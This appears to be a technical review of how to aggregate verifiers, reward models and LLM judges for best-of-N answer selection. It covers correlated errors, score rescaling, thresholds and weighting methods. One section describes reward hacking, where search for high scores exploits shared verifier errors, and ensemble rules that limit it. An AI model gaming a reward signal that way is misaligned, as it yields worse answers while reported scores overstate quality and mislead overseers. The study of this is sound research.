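Accuracy weights closed less than 1% of the gap between the majority vote and the independent judges on MNLI and none of it elsewhere. Dawid-Skene closed at most 10.5% of the gap, on AlphaNLI. Correlation-based weights closed 20.6% on RewardBench but did worse than a plain majority on AlphaNLI, and Kohli considers them unstable.

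Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can get a third independent vote out of such a panel is stronger than the results support. Using one judge alone means giving the others zero weight, and the best judge closed 46% of the gap on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. Kohli identified that judge in hindsight, but its scores show that much better weights existed than the ones the three methods found.

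The test of accuracy weights was also almost certain to show no effect, because the judges' accuracies on MNLI range only from 64% to 72%. If those accuracies are used as the weights, even the four best judges can't outvote the other five, so the weights change the result only when a three-way vote ends in a tie. The log-odds weights described earlier would hardly ever reverse a five-to-four vote either. The experiment still shows that the panel falls far short of nine independent judges, and that weighting by small differences in accuracy can't make up the shortfall.

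Kohli's figures come from classification and preference tasks. In best-of-N selection, only errors that change the ranking of a question's candidates matter, and their correlation could be higher or lower.

### Model families, training data and objectives

Taking each judge from a different company does not necessarily make a panel more independent. Kohli kept the most accurate judge from each of the seven families and found that the panel counted as 1.93 independent votes. The average for all panels of seven drawn from the nine judges was 2.09, so choosing by family gave slightly less independence than choosing at random. Kohli attributes this to keeping the most accurate judges, which tend to fail on the same hard items.

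The two same-family pairs had correlations of about 0.44 on MNLI, only slightly above the average of 0.39 for pairs from different families. The three most correlated pairs were all from different families: Claude with Gemini (0.60), GPT-4o with Claude (0.59) and Mistral with DeepSeek (0.56). Family mattered more on RewardBench, where same-family correlations were 0.11 higher than the rest. Two same-family pairs are too few to show how much a shared developer matters in general.

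Removing judges also shows that individual accuracy alone is a poor guide to which ones to keep. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked fifth of the nine in accuracy on MNLI, but dropping it raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points, more than dropping any other judge. Its errors overlapped heavily with those of Claude and GPT-4o, so when all three made the same mistake, their votes could make the panel's answer wrong.

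Shared errors are not always this severe. Lee and colleagues used nine open-weight language models to verify answers to Olympiad problems and found that the models were similar in strength and nearly conditionally independent. Their naive ensemble beat the best single verifier in this setting. The two studies used different judges and tasks, so a developer has to measure the correlation between verifiers on the answers at hand rather than assume it carries over from another application.

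Some evidence suggests that reward models differ more usefully when their pretraining varies than when only their fine-tuning does. Developers usually make a reward model by fine-tuning a pretrained language model on preference data. Each stage begins from a random seed that fixes choices such as the order of the data. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) cites a finding from *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) that ensembles with different pretraining seeds were more robust to optimisation than ensembles that shared a pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning seeds. Reward models that agree on the training data can score new kinds of answer very differently, because the preference data do not determine those scores.

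A panel can also mix training objectives. A reward model that predicts human preferences might overrate a fluent but wrong answer that a judge prompted to check each step would reject. This is plausible, but neither study tested it. Kohli's panel contained only LLM judges, and Afrin and Shihab's contained only reward models.

### Different prompts and aspects

Prompting one model in several ways is easier than finding several good models. Lifshitz and colleagues built 20 verifiers from two models, Gemini-1.5-Flash and GPT-4o-mini. They varied which aspect of an answer the prompt told the model to check, such as its logic, facts or units, and how to check it, such as by giving an immediate verdict or checking each step. For each subject, they kept the subset of verifiers that worked best on validation questions.

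In one example, five verifiers checked a wrong solution to a mathematics problem. The verifier that checked unit conversions found no units in the problem and approved the answer. A second verifier, which gave its verdict without reasoning first, also approved it, but the other three found the mistake. Giving verifiers narrow questions can make their errors differ, but when a verifier has nothing relevant to check, its approval is not evidence that the answer is correct.

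Lifshitz and colleagues averaged the accuracy of all possible panels of each size to see what extra verifiers contribute. In most cases accuracy rose with the number of verifiers, by up to 10% for large generators and 20% for small ones, with some diminishing returns. In some cases it fell at first. These gains are relative to using no verifier, so they include the benefit of the first one and overstate the benefit of adding different ones.

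Two further comparisons are more informative. Each covered eight cases, pairing four generators with MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond. The selected subset beat the full set of 20 verifiers in seven cases and tied in the other, with an average lead of 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro and 1.5 on GPQA Diamond. It also beat the best single verifier, queried as many times as the subset had members, in seven cases, with average leads of 1.2 and 1.5 points. The exception was Gemini-1.5-Pro's answers on GPQA Diamond, where the repeated queries scored 55% and the subset 49%. The GPQA test had only 100 questions, so each point is one question.

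Another set of results bears on how much of the gain comes from having a second model. When Gemini-1.5-Flash or GPT-4o-mini generated the answers, Lifshitz and colleagues also tried panels in which every verifier was that same model with a different prompt. The panels selected from both models did better in five of eight comparisons and worse in three, with an average lead of 1.4 points. The researchers tuned the single-model panels to the generator in question and the others to all eight generators, so the comparison probably understates the value of a second model. Even so, prompts alone seem to supply a good part of the benefit.

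Kohli's experiments with prompts are less encouraging, but every judge received the same new prompt each time. Rewording the instructions or reversing the order of the labels left the nine judges at 2.15 to 2.17 effective votes, and asking them to reason step by step lowered the number to 1.94. These results suggest that no single wording caused the shared errors, but they don't show what would happen if each judge had its own prompt.

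### Asking the same verifier again

An LLM judge samples its verdict, so a developer can query it several times and average the results. Lee and colleagues argue that this achieves little. Repeated verdicts on the same answer are interchangeable, so the best way to combine them is an equally weighted average. Averaging does not change any answer's expected score, so the average scores of right and wrong answers stay the same, as does the balanced accuracy computed from them. As the number of repetitions grows, the noisy verifier approaches a deterministic one with the same balanced accuracy.

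Lee and colleagues note that balanced accuracy does not determine selection accuracy, and this gap in the argument is large. Suppose a judge accepts a right answer 70% of the time and a wrong one 40% of the time. With one verdict on each and a coin toss for ties, it picks the right answer with probability 0.65. With many verdicts it almost always does, because 70% reliably exceeds 40%, and yet its balanced accuracy is 0.65 throughout. Now suppose the judge accepts a different wrong answer 80% of the time:

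| Verdicts per answer | Wrong answer accepted 40% of the time | Wrong answer accepted 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.36 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.00 |

Each entry is the probability of picking the right answer. Repetition averages out random noise, which helps when the judge scores the right answer higher on average. When it scores the wrong answer higher, it picks correctly only because of noise, so enough repetition makes an error almost certain.

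The effective number of votes can also be calculated for repeated runs of one verifier. Two runs share all of the verifier's systematic error, so their correlation $r$ is the share of the error variance that is systematic. If that share is 90%, even unlimited runs are equivalent to only about 1.1 independent votes. A verifier that always returns the same verdict on the same answer has a correlation of 1, so repeated runs add nothing.

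How much repetition helps therefore has to be measured. Lee and colleagues cite experiments by Saad-Falcon and colleagues in which sampling a strong verifier five times typically selected answers no better than sampling it once. This is consistent with a verifier whose errors are mostly systematic. Repetition helps more when a judge's yes/no verdicts vary between samples and leave many candidates tied, because averaging the verdicts gives a finer score. If the judge answers without reasoning first, its probability for the token "Yes" gives the same average in a single query.

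### Why search makes shared errors worse

So far, the candidates have been a fixed set, but best-of-N selection searches for the highest score. A high score can come from high quality or from a large error in the candidate's favour, so the winning answer tends to have both. Researchers call it *reward hacking* or *overoptimisation* when the search raises scores through the verifier's errors instead of through better answers.

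Afrin and Shihab describe how Gao and colleagues (2023) optimised answers against a small reward model and used a larger one as a stand-in for human judgement. The larger model's scores rose at first and then fell as the optimisation continued. In the same year, Coste and colleagues compared ways of combining the scores from an ensemble of reward models, including taking the average or the lowest. They found that cautious rules such as taking the lowest score could greatly reduce this overoptimisation, particularly when the training labels were noisy. Under that rule, an answer that exploits one member's error fails if another member scores it low. Eisenstein and colleagues found that even ensembles with different pretraining seeds had some failures in common, which optimisation could still exploit.

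Afrin and Shihab put a bound on the damage. Let $v$ be the variance of the panel's average error across candidates for one question, and suppose that large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with that variance. The average score then overstates the quality of the selected answer by at most

$$\sqrt{2v\ln N}$$

in expectation, apart from any error common to all candidates. The expected loss of quality relative to the best candidate is at most twice that. More candidates raise the bound slowly. More verifiers lower it by reducing $v$, but if each verifier's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and every pair has correlation $r$, $v$ can never fall below $r\sigma^2$.

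With normal distributions, it is possible to calculate the expected result instead of a bound. Let quality and each verifier's error both have variance 1 and be independent of each other. Selecting the best-scoring of 100 candidates then gives:

| Panel | Variance of average error | Quality of selected answer | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verifier | 1.00 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 33 verifiers, correlation 0.3 | 0.32 | 2.18 | 0.70 |
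| 33 independent verifiers | 0.03 | 2.47 | 0.07 |
| Perfect verifier | 0.00 | 2.51 | 0.00 |

Quality and overstatement are measured in standard deviations of answer quality. The 33 verifiers still help when their errors are correlated, but they overstate the selected answer's quality by about ten times as much as verifiers with independent errors would.

In this model a larger $N$ always improves the selected answer on average, because high scores still partly reflect quality. The decline that Gao and colleagues observed requires a worse kind of error, such as a feature that makes every verifier give a wrong answer the top score. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is wrong and has such a feature. A pool of 10 candidates contains such an answer 1% of the time, a pool of 100 about 10% of the time, and a pool of 1,000 about 63% of the time. The panel selects such an answer whenever the pool contains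 one, regardless of how many verifiers it has or what positive weights they carry.

### Disagreement does not reveal shared errors

It would be convenient if a panel's disagreement showed when to distrust it. Afrin and Shihab prove that it can't do this in general. Write verifier $j$'s error as $c+u_j$, where $c$ is common to all $m$ verifiers and the $u_j$ are independent of it and of one another, with the same variance. Then

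$$\text{variance of the average error}=\operatorname{Var}(c)+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{m},$$

$$\text{expected disagreement}=\frac{m-1}{m}\operatorname{Var}(u),$$

where disagreement means the average squared distance between the verifiers' scores and their mean. The common error appears in the first line but not in the second.

Suppose two panels each have four verifiers, and every verifier has an error variance of 1. In the first panel, the verifiers share none of their error, so disagreement is 0.75 and the variance of the average error is 0.25. In the second, 90% of the error variance is shared, so disagreement falls to 0.075 and the variance of the average error rises to 0.925. The second panel is far less reliable, even though its verifiers agree more closely.

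No calculation on the scores alone can show whether verifiers share an error. If every verifier scores one answer two points above another, the first answer may be two points better, or the two may be equally good and every verifier may overrate the first. The scores are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as correct labels, or an assumption about how errors arise. For the same reason, shared errors can mislead methods that estimate weights without labels.

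When there is no answer key, researchers often treat a stronger judge's score as an answer's true quality. The judge's mistakes then count as errors by every verifier, which makes the verifiers' errors look more correlated than they are. In a simulation by Afrin and Shihab, the true variance of the average error was 0.625, and a noisy reference judge raised the estimate to as much as 1.626.

Two reference judges with independent errors would solve the problem, because neither judge's noise would contribute to the covariance between errors measured against one and errors measured against the other. Using two such judges kept the estimate at about 0.62 in the simulation. Real reference judges may not have independent errors. Afrin and Shihab compared two reward models from different families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 between their scores on GSM8K answers, but −0.21 on open-ended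 prompts.

### Tests with real reward models

Afrin and Shihab also tested five reward models, three built on DeBERTa, one on Gemma-2B and one on Mistral-7B. Two small generators produced 32 candidates per prompt, and a Llama-family reward model kept out of the panels measured their quality. A panel of four models that included DeBERTa, Gemma and Mistral was equivalent to only about 1.5 independent votes.

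Using those four reward models instead of one reduced the overstatement from 1.19 to 0.80 with one generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 with the other. The loss of quality relative to the best candidate shrank less, from 1.80 to 1.62 and from 1.72 to 1.45. A panel can thus overstate quality much less without choosing much better answers. These figures compare particular panels and depend on a learned reference, so they are weak evidence about the effect of panel size in general.

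The second experiment avoids both weaknesses. It used GSM8K problems, whose answers a program can check, and covered all 31 panels that the five reward models can form. With 32 candidates per problem, the equal average of all five selected a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the average individual reward model (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8 points).

The experiment detected no benefit from weighting. Out of 120 test problems, the equal average chose a correct answer on 12, compared with 13 for weights based on the error covariances, 13 for ranking answers by their lowest score in the panel, and 9 for the best single reward model, which Afrin and Shihab had picked without using the test problems. The equal average did not differ reliably from any of these alternatives. Only 3% of the generator's samples were correct, so the test could have missed a useful improvement.

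Afrin and Shihab tried to use measured errors to guarantee an upper limit on how far the panel could overrate the selected answer. With 80 pairs of answers, the limit was no tighter than the one already implied by the range of the scores, and they estimate that a useful limit would take about 100,000 pairs. Measuring the average correlation takes much less data. Kohli's estimate of the effective number of votes settled after 200 to 300 labelled items, so it is practical to compare candidate panels before setting any weights.

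## Putting scores on one scale and removing bad verifiers

The verifiers in a panel score answers on different scales. A reward model may give scores from −20 to 20, while an LLM judge returns 0 or 1. If a developer averages the raw scores, the reward model's scores almost entirely determine which answer is chosen, even though both verifiers have the same nominal weight.

### Hidden weights in raw scores

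Take three candidates for one question, of which only the first is right:

| Candidate | Correct? | Reward model | Judge | Average, raw scores | Average, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 11 | 1 | 6.0 | 0.89 |
| 2 | no | 14 | 0 | 7.0 | 0.43 |
| 3 | no | −8 | 0 | −4.0 | 0.15 |

Candidate 2 has the highest raw average. The judge's verdict changes the average by only half a point, so it can change the choice only when the reward model's scores are within a point of each other. The last column shows the averages after rescaling the reward model's range to 0 to 1, and candidate 1 has the highest average there.

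Rescaling replaces one set of weights with another. It makes the judge 40 times as influential relative to the reward model. The reward model can no longer overrule the judge, because even the largest possible gap between two reward scores would only produce a tie.

In general, let $\sigma_k$ be the standard deviation of verifier $k$'s scores among the candidates for a question, and $z_{jk}$ its score for candidate $j$ in units of that standard deviation. Then

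$$\frac1m\sum_k s_{jk}=\frac1m\sum_k \sigma_k z_{jk}.$$

Giving raw scores equal weights is the same as weighting each verifier's standardised scores by $\sigma_k$, the standard deviation of its raw scores. Verifiers with a larger spread therefore have more influence, though a large spread is not evidence of quality. Adding a constant to all of a verifier's scores doesn't affect which answer is chosen, because it raises every candidate equally.

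A developer also has to decide whether to measure the spread of scores across the whole dataset or within each question. Iyengar studied a verifier that scored software patches and found that a task's mean score correlated at 0.59 with the share of its patches that solved it. A random correct patch outscored a random incorrect one 79% of the time when pairs were drawn from all tasks, but 75% of the time when both patches were for the same task. As with Landesberg's judge, part of the spread across a dataset reflects differences between questions, which don't help in choosing among answers to the same question. Rescaling each question separately avoids this problem but can exaggerate noise, for example by turning scores of 3.01, 3.00 and 2.99 into 1, 0.5 and 0.

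### Four ways to rescale

Here are one reward model's scores for five candidates, converted in four ways. For the percentile column, suppose that 5% of the model's scores across the dataset lie below −5 and 5% lie above 5. The vote column uses a threshold of 3.2.

| Raw score | Min-max | Percentile | Rank | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 4.0 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1 |
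| 3.5 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3.0 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0 |
| −15.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0 |

Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest score from each score and divides by the range. It keeps the order of the candidates and the relative sizes of the gaps, but one extreme score can set the range. Here the −15 leaves the three middle candidates within 0.04 of one another, so the choice among them will depend on the other verifiers' scores.

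Scores with the same range can also have different spreads. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that some verifiers' scores cluster at two extremes, while others' cluster towards one end. A verifier that splits answers evenly between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of 0.5. If another verifier's standard deviation is 0.1, an equal average gives the first five times as much influence. Dividing scores by their standard deviation instead of their range would remove this difference.

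Percentile scaling maps the 5th percentile to 0 and the 95th to 1, and sets scores outside that range to 0 or 1. Rare extreme scores then have little effect on the scale, and the cut-off limits the damage when an answer gets an extreme score by exploiting a reward model's error. However, all answers above the upper cut-off tie, and best-of-N selection often has to choose among those answers. The Weaver paper's appendix describes min-max scaling in one place and percentile scaling in another, and does not specify which results used which.

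Ranks stay the same under any change of units that preserves order. However, they discard the size of the gaps between scores, so neighboring candidates with scores of 9.0 and 4.0 are as far apart in rank as neighbors with 3.5 and 3.0. Ranks also give a yes/no judge a fixed influence. If tied candidates share their average rank, the accepted candidates rank above the rejected ones by half the total number of candidates, however many the judge accepts. With 100 candidates, one acceptance offsets a lead of 50 places in a reward model's ranking.

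Converting a score to a vote keeps only which side of a threshold the score falls on. In the table, 9.0 and 3.5 become the same vote, while 3.5 and 3.0 become opposite votes. *Aggregating LLM-Based Weak Verifiers for Spatial Layout Generation* (2026) also lets verifiers abstain and takes the majority among those that vote. Abstaining would have been appropriate for the unit-conversion verifier described earlier, which had no units to check.

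### What a vote loses

Under the normal model used earlier, a threshold midway between the average scores of right and wrong answers keeps about 80% of a weak verifier's separation. A panel of independent verifiers would need about 1.6 times as many members to make up the loss. A threshold that accepts only a tenth of the answers keeps about 58% of the separation.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured the loss from turning continuous scores into votes by fitting logistic regression to both. Logistic regression learns weights from labelled answers so that the weighted scores predict the probability that an answer is right. MMLU and MMLU Pro are multiple-choice exams across many subjects, and BBH is a set of reasoning tasks.

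| Selection accuracy, % | Votes | Continuous scores | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 93.1 | 97.2 | 4.1 |
| GPQA | 74.3 | 78.1 | 3.8 |
| MMLU (college subjects) | 87.5 | 90.4 | 2.9 |
| MMLU Pro | 87.1 | 92.0 | 4.9 |
| BBH | 90.1 | 96.5 | 6.4 |

These gains may overstate the advantage of continuous scores. The regression's 92.0% accuracy on MMLU Pro equals Pass@100, which means it selected a correct answer for every question that had one. That is hard to believe unless the researchers tested it on the same answers they had fitted it to, as they did in another comparison of weighted ensembles. Continuous scores let a regression fit such answers more closely.

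The advantage is smaller when labels are scarce. The same group trained the regression on 1% to 20% of the questions and compared continuous scores with votes under three threshold rules. Selection accuracy differed modestly, but the researchers judged votes more robust with few labels. Accepting only the top 15% of each verifier's scores worked particularly well on GPQA.

Weaver uses votes because its method for estimating weights requires them, but a developer can use votes for estimation and still select answers by their scores. Lee and colleagues convert scores to votes to estimate each verifier's quality, then use those estimates to fit an ensemble that works on the original scores.

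### Thresholds when right answers are rare

The best threshold for a vote depends on how many of the candidates are right. The share of accepted answers that are right, which researchers call precision, is the limit in Iyengar's formula from the first section. If a share $p$ of the candidates are right, it equals

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{TPR}\cdot p}{\text{TPR}\cdot p+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-p)},$$

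where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Suppose $p$ is 0.1, the true positive rate is 0.8 and the false positive rate is 0.2. Out of 100 candidates the verifier accepts 8 right and 18 wrong ones, and precision is 0.31. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.05 raises precision to 0.64. Raising the true positive rate to 1 instead would raise it only to 0.36.

A stricter threshold usually rejects some right answers too. Whether that matters depends on the number of candidates, as the full formula shows. The table again takes $p=0.1$ and gives the probability of returning a right answer, with a random choice among accepted candidates and a failure if the verifier accepts none:

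| Candidates | Lenient threshold (TPR 0.8, FPR 0.2) | Strict threshold (TPR 0.4, FPR 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| 16 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| 64 | 0.31 | 0.67 |

The strict verifier often accepts nothing when there are few candidates, but when there are many, it can miss most of the right answers and still work, because it only needs to accept one right answer and very few wrong ones.

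Iyengar found the same pattern on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. An AI agent wrote patches, and an LLM verifier estimated the probability that each patch was correct. With one patch per issue, a threshold of 0.5 lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected correct patches when there were no others to accept. Iyengar's planning method chose no threshold for one patch, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one for four or more. With 16 patches, submitting the highest-scoring one beat the best fixed threshold by 4.4 points. A developer with a single verifier that gives graded scores therefore has little reason to convert them to votes.

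A judge that returns only yes or no has no threshold to raise, but a developer can change its prompt. Saad-Falcon and colleagues gave 250 labelled examples to software that searches for better prompts. The best judge's precision rose by 3.8% on average, often because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers.

Thresholds may also need resetting when the generator changes. Iyengar found that, with 16 of 19 reward models, wrong MATH-500 answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model passed a fixed threshold more often than wrong answers from an 8-billion-parameter one. After Iyengar reset the thresholds so that 90% of each generator's right answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often with only 9 of the 19.

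### When another verification pass helps

A second verification pass changes the rates at which correct and incorrect answers are accepted, and its effect on precision depends on the ratio between those rates. Suppose two verifiers each accept correct answers at a rate of 0.8 and incorrect ones at 0.2, with independent errors. If both must accept an answer, the rates become 0.64 and 0.04, and precision rises from 0.31 to 0.64 when the share of correct answers is $p=0.1$. If one acceptance is enough, the rates become 0.96 and 0.36, and precision falls to 0.23.

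Iyengar proves that adding calls to a majority vote over repeated calls raises precision only if it multiplies the true positive rate by a larger factor than the false positive rate. Suppose that 60% of wrong answers each have a 75% chance of being accepted by a call, and the other 40% each have a 5% chance. A single call then accepts 47% of wrong answers, but a majority vote over very many calls accepts 60%.

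Whether this lowers precision depends on how the calls judge right answers. If every call accepts the same 90% of them, extra calls don't change the true positive rate, and with $p=0.4$ precision falls from 0.56 to 0.50. If instead each call accepts any given right answer 60% of the time, a majority vote over many calls accepts nearly all of them, and precision rises from 0.46 to 0.53 even though the panel also accepts more wrong answers.

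Iyengar also tested this with the eight LLM judges from the Weaver data, drawing a judge at random for each call. On MATH-500, a majority vote of nine calls accepted 3% more right answers and 5% more wrong ones than a single call did. Precision fell on 61% of the questions, and selection accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points. On GPQA, the majority vote accepted 7% more right answers and 25% fewer wrong ones. Selection accuracy rose by 1.2 points with four candidates and 4.8 points with 64.

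### Weaver's filter

No threshold helps if a verifier's scores are unrelated to correctness, so Weaver drops some verifiers before it estimates weights. It uses a few labelled questions to estimate the share of candidates that are right, then compares this with the share each verifier accepts:

| Share of candidates that are right | Verifiers that Weaver drops |
|---|---|
| Below 20% | Those that accept more than 80% |
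| 20% to 80% | Those that accept less than 20% or more than 80% |
| Above 80% | Those that accept less than 20% |

If half the candidates are right, a verifier that accepts 99% of them can't have a true positive rate more than 2 points above its false positive rate. If 99% are right, the same acceptance rate could belong to an excellent verifier. In general, a verifier that accepts a share $a$ of the candidates, with $a$ at least as large as $p$, satisfies

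$$\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}\le\frac{1-a}{1-p}.$$

For a verifier that accepts 80% of candidates, the limit is 0.40 when half the candidates are correct and 0.91 when 78% are correct, as on MATH500. The rule can therefore remove good verifiers when the share of correct answers is just under 80%.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested the filter by dropping different groups of verifiers:

| Selection accuracy, % | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU | MMLU Pro | Average |
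|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No verifiers dropped | 90.4 | 52.0 | 91.1 | 84.2 | 79.4 |
| Dropped if they reject nearly everything | 93.4 | 60.6 | 91.7 | 91.0 | 84.2 |
| Dropped if they accept nearly everything | 83.4 | 69.7 | 87.9 | 78.4 | 79.9 |
| Both groups dropped | 90.8 | 72.7 | 92.4 | 85.0 | 85.2 |
| *Share of candidates that are right* | 78.0 | 42.9 | 82.6 | 69.9 | |

Dropping only the verifiers that accept nearly everything raised accuracy by 17.7 points on GPQA Diamond, where fewer than half the candidate answers are right. It lowered accuracy on the other three benchmarks, where at least 70% are right and a good verifier should therefore accept most answers. On MATH500 and MMLU Pro, dropping only the verifiers that reject nearly everything worked better than Weaver's rule, which drops both groups.

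Dropping both groups raises the average by 5.8 points, and nearly 90% of that gain comes from GPQA Diamond. The results reported for Diamond probably come from the larger GPQA set that contains it. Lee and colleagues list the two sets separately, and their Pass@1 and Pass@100 for the larger set match those the Weaver paper reports for Diamond. The GPQA result also looks fragile. Iyengar used the Weaver group's released scores to select GPQA answers and got only about 43% right, less than with a single judge call.

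Acceptance rates can't be used to identify a verifier that accepts half the answers at random. Saad-Falcon and colleagues had already excluded reward models that ranked answers no better than chance on the benchmarks' training questions, a check that requires labels. Such checks matter because estimating weights without labels generally requires most verifiers to beat chance. Where labels are available, calibrating all the judges can work better than dropping the weak ones.

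Testing verifiers on labelled answers can also lead to keeping the wrong one if the wrong answers in the test are unlike those the verifier will face. *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (2026) compared models that judge statements about videos, using two tests. The false statements in one test denied an event, while those in the other closely matched the true statements in content. The verifier chosen with the denial test scored 81.88% on event denials, and the one chosen with the content-matched test scored 55.82% on them. But in a separate test of choosing among five answers, the second verifier scored about 53% and the first about 48%.

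### Gains that come before the weights

Much of Weaver's reported gain depends on these preparatory steps. Lee and colleagues ran a naive ensemble on the same data and got an average of 83.0% across the four benchmarks, using the larger GPQA set. Without its filter, Weaver averages 79.4% and does worse than the naive ensemble on every benchmark, so its weights alone did not beat equal weighting. The two teams' implementations may differ, and Weaver's conversion to votes may explain part of the shortfall. Weaver averages 85.2% when it drops both groups of verifiers.

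The effect of the thresholds is harder to determine because the Weaver paper's tables conflict. In one table, a fixed threshold of 0.5 gives an average of 79.0%, and using labels from 5% of the data raises this to 87.5%. In another, the fixed threshold gives 87.7%, the paper's headline result, and searching for better thresholds adds one point. The 79.0% run may also have lacked the filter, since its GPQA Diamond score of 52.0% matches that of the unfiltered run.

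Results in two tables also conflict on how few labels are enough. With a development set of 1% of the data, the first table lists an average of 84.5%, although its four benchmark scores average 83.9%, and the second lists 87.5%. According to the captions, the labels are used to estimate the share of right answers in the first table and to set thresholds in the second, but the text cites the first as evidence about thresholds. On MATH500, 1% is five questions with 100 candidates each. Because the tables conflict, it is unclear whether so few questions are enough or whether Weaver needs several times as many.

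## Setting weights from labelled answers

A developer with some correctly labelled answers can measure how good each verifier is and set the weights accordingly. The simplest methods use the labels only to choose verifiers. More elaborate methods estimate a separate weight for each verifier and generally need more labels.

### Keeping the best verifier, or the best few

The simplest option is to run every verifier on the labelled answers and keep the most accurate one. This requires no assumption about how the verifiers' errors overlap, but it discards any useful information from the others.

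When a developer has few labelled answers, the verifier that scores highest on them often does so by luck. Suppose 33 verifiers err independently, one is 80% accurate and the other 32 are 70% accurate, and the developer has ten labelled answers. If ties are broken at random, the developer picks the best verifier only about 10% of the time. The chosen verifier gets 96% of the labelled answers right on average, but its true accuracy averages 71%. Even with 100 labelled answers, the developer would pick the best verifier only about half the time.

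Keeping the top $k$ verifiers at equal weight is less risky, because one bad choice affects only a $1/k$ share of the score. Ranking by accuracy doesn't account for overlap between verifiers, so several near-duplicates can end up at the top. The developer also has to choose $k$, and trying many values on the same few labels makes it more likely that the chosen value scored best by chance.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues built ensembles of 1 to 15 verifiers, adding them in order of individual accuracy. Larger ensembles beat the best single verifier by up to 8.5%, but the gains diminished as the ensemble grew. The researchers attribute the diminishing gains to verifiers sharing biases on hard examples.

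### Log-odds weights and naive Bayes

Log-odds weights require an estimate of each verifier's accuracy. The obvious estimate fails when a verifier gets every labelled answer right, because its weight becomes infinite and it overrules all the others. Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, avoids this by adding one to the counts of right and wrong verdicts. A verifier that judges $c$ of $n$ labelled answers correctly then gets

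$$w=\ln\frac{c+1}{n-c+1}.$$

A verifier with ten correct verdicts out of ten gets a weight of 2.40, one with nine out of ten gets 1.61, and one with no labelled answers gets zero. The correction has less effect on the weight as the number of labelled answers grows.

Li compared log-odds weights with pruning a panel to its top half or top third, using 30 simulated judges with a mean accuracy of 0.70. When the judges were almost equally accurate, log-odds weights beat the better of the two pruning rules by 3.2 points, because pruning discarded useful votes. When the standard deviation of their accuracies was 0.15 or more, both methods were almost perfect. The simulation tests a theorem about independent judges, so it does not measure any benefit from pruning redundant ones.

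Naive Bayes estimates two rates for each verifier, so it can handle a judge that accepts too much. With $\pi$ for the share of answers that are right, $\tau_k$ for verifier $k$'s true positive rate and $f_k$ for its false positive rate, the log-odds that an answer is right are

$$\ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}+\sum_{k\text{ accepts}}\ln\frac{\tau_k}{f_k}+\sum_{k\text{ rejects}}\ln\frac{1-\tau_k}{1-f_k}.$$

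For 33 verifiers this requires 67 numbers, all of them simple proportions. The formula needs so few only because it assumes conditional independence. Without that assumption, the developer would need the probability of every possible pattern of verdicts, about 8.6 billion numbers for right answers and as many for wrong ones.

The estimated rates are unreliable when few of the labelled answers are right, or few are wrong. If only two of 20 labelled answers are right and a verifier accepts both, its estimated true positive rate is 1. Any answer that verifier later rejects is then given zero probability of being correct, whatever the other verifiers output. Adding one to the counts prevents the zero.

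More labels can't correct naive Bayes' assumption that verifiers make independent errors. Suppose verifier A is 80% accurate and verifier B is 90% accurate, with independent errors, and the panel also contains an exact copy of A. Naive Bayes gives B a weight of 2.20 and A and its copy 1.39 each. Together, A and its copy outweigh B, so the ensemble always follows A and is less accurate than B alone.

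### Logistic regression

Logistic regression estimates all the weights together. It models the probability that an answer is right as

$$P(Y=1\mid s_1,\dots,s_m)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+w_1s_1+\cdots+w_ms_m)}}$$

and chooses the constant $b$ and the weights that make the observed labels most likely. In the example above, it would give A and its copy a combined weight equal to what A would get alone, so the ensemble would follow B. It doesn't assume that the verifiers are independent, but it does assume that their contributions add up. It can't represent a rule such as trusting A only when B accepts.

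For 33 verifiers the regression has only 34 parameters, about half as many as naive Bayes, but it has to separate the verifiers' contributions. If two verifiers agree on 95% of answers, only about five of 100 labelled answers help determine which should get more weight. With fewer labelled answers than verifiers, many sets of weights usually fit the labels perfectly, and most of them will work badly on new answers. Developers therefore penalise large weights. They can instead penalise distance from equal weights, which keeps the ensemble close to the unweighted one until there is enough evidence for different weights.

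If the regression pools answers to many questions, a verifier can also get a large weight just by giving high scores to answers to easy questions, which doesn't help best-of-N selection.

### How many labels the weights need

Saad-Falcon and colleagues compared weighted ensembles with the naive ensemble on answers from Llama 3.3 70B. They used 33 reward models and LLM judges with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Weights learned from labels raised selection accuracy by 7.8 points on average and 11.2 at most, compared with 3.6 points for keeping only the best verifiers.

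These gains are upper bounds on what the methods would achieve on new questions, because the researchers used the correct labels for all the test answers to choose the verifiers and fit the weights. Other weights might do better, since logistic regression fits the labels of individual answers and does not directly maximise the number of questions on which the top answer is right.

The average fall of 20.1% with labels for 1% of the data is much larger than the 7.8 points gained from learned weights. If both averages cover the same tasks, the ensemble weighted using 1% of the labels was roughly 10 to 12 points below the naive one, depending on whether the 20.1% is relative or in points.

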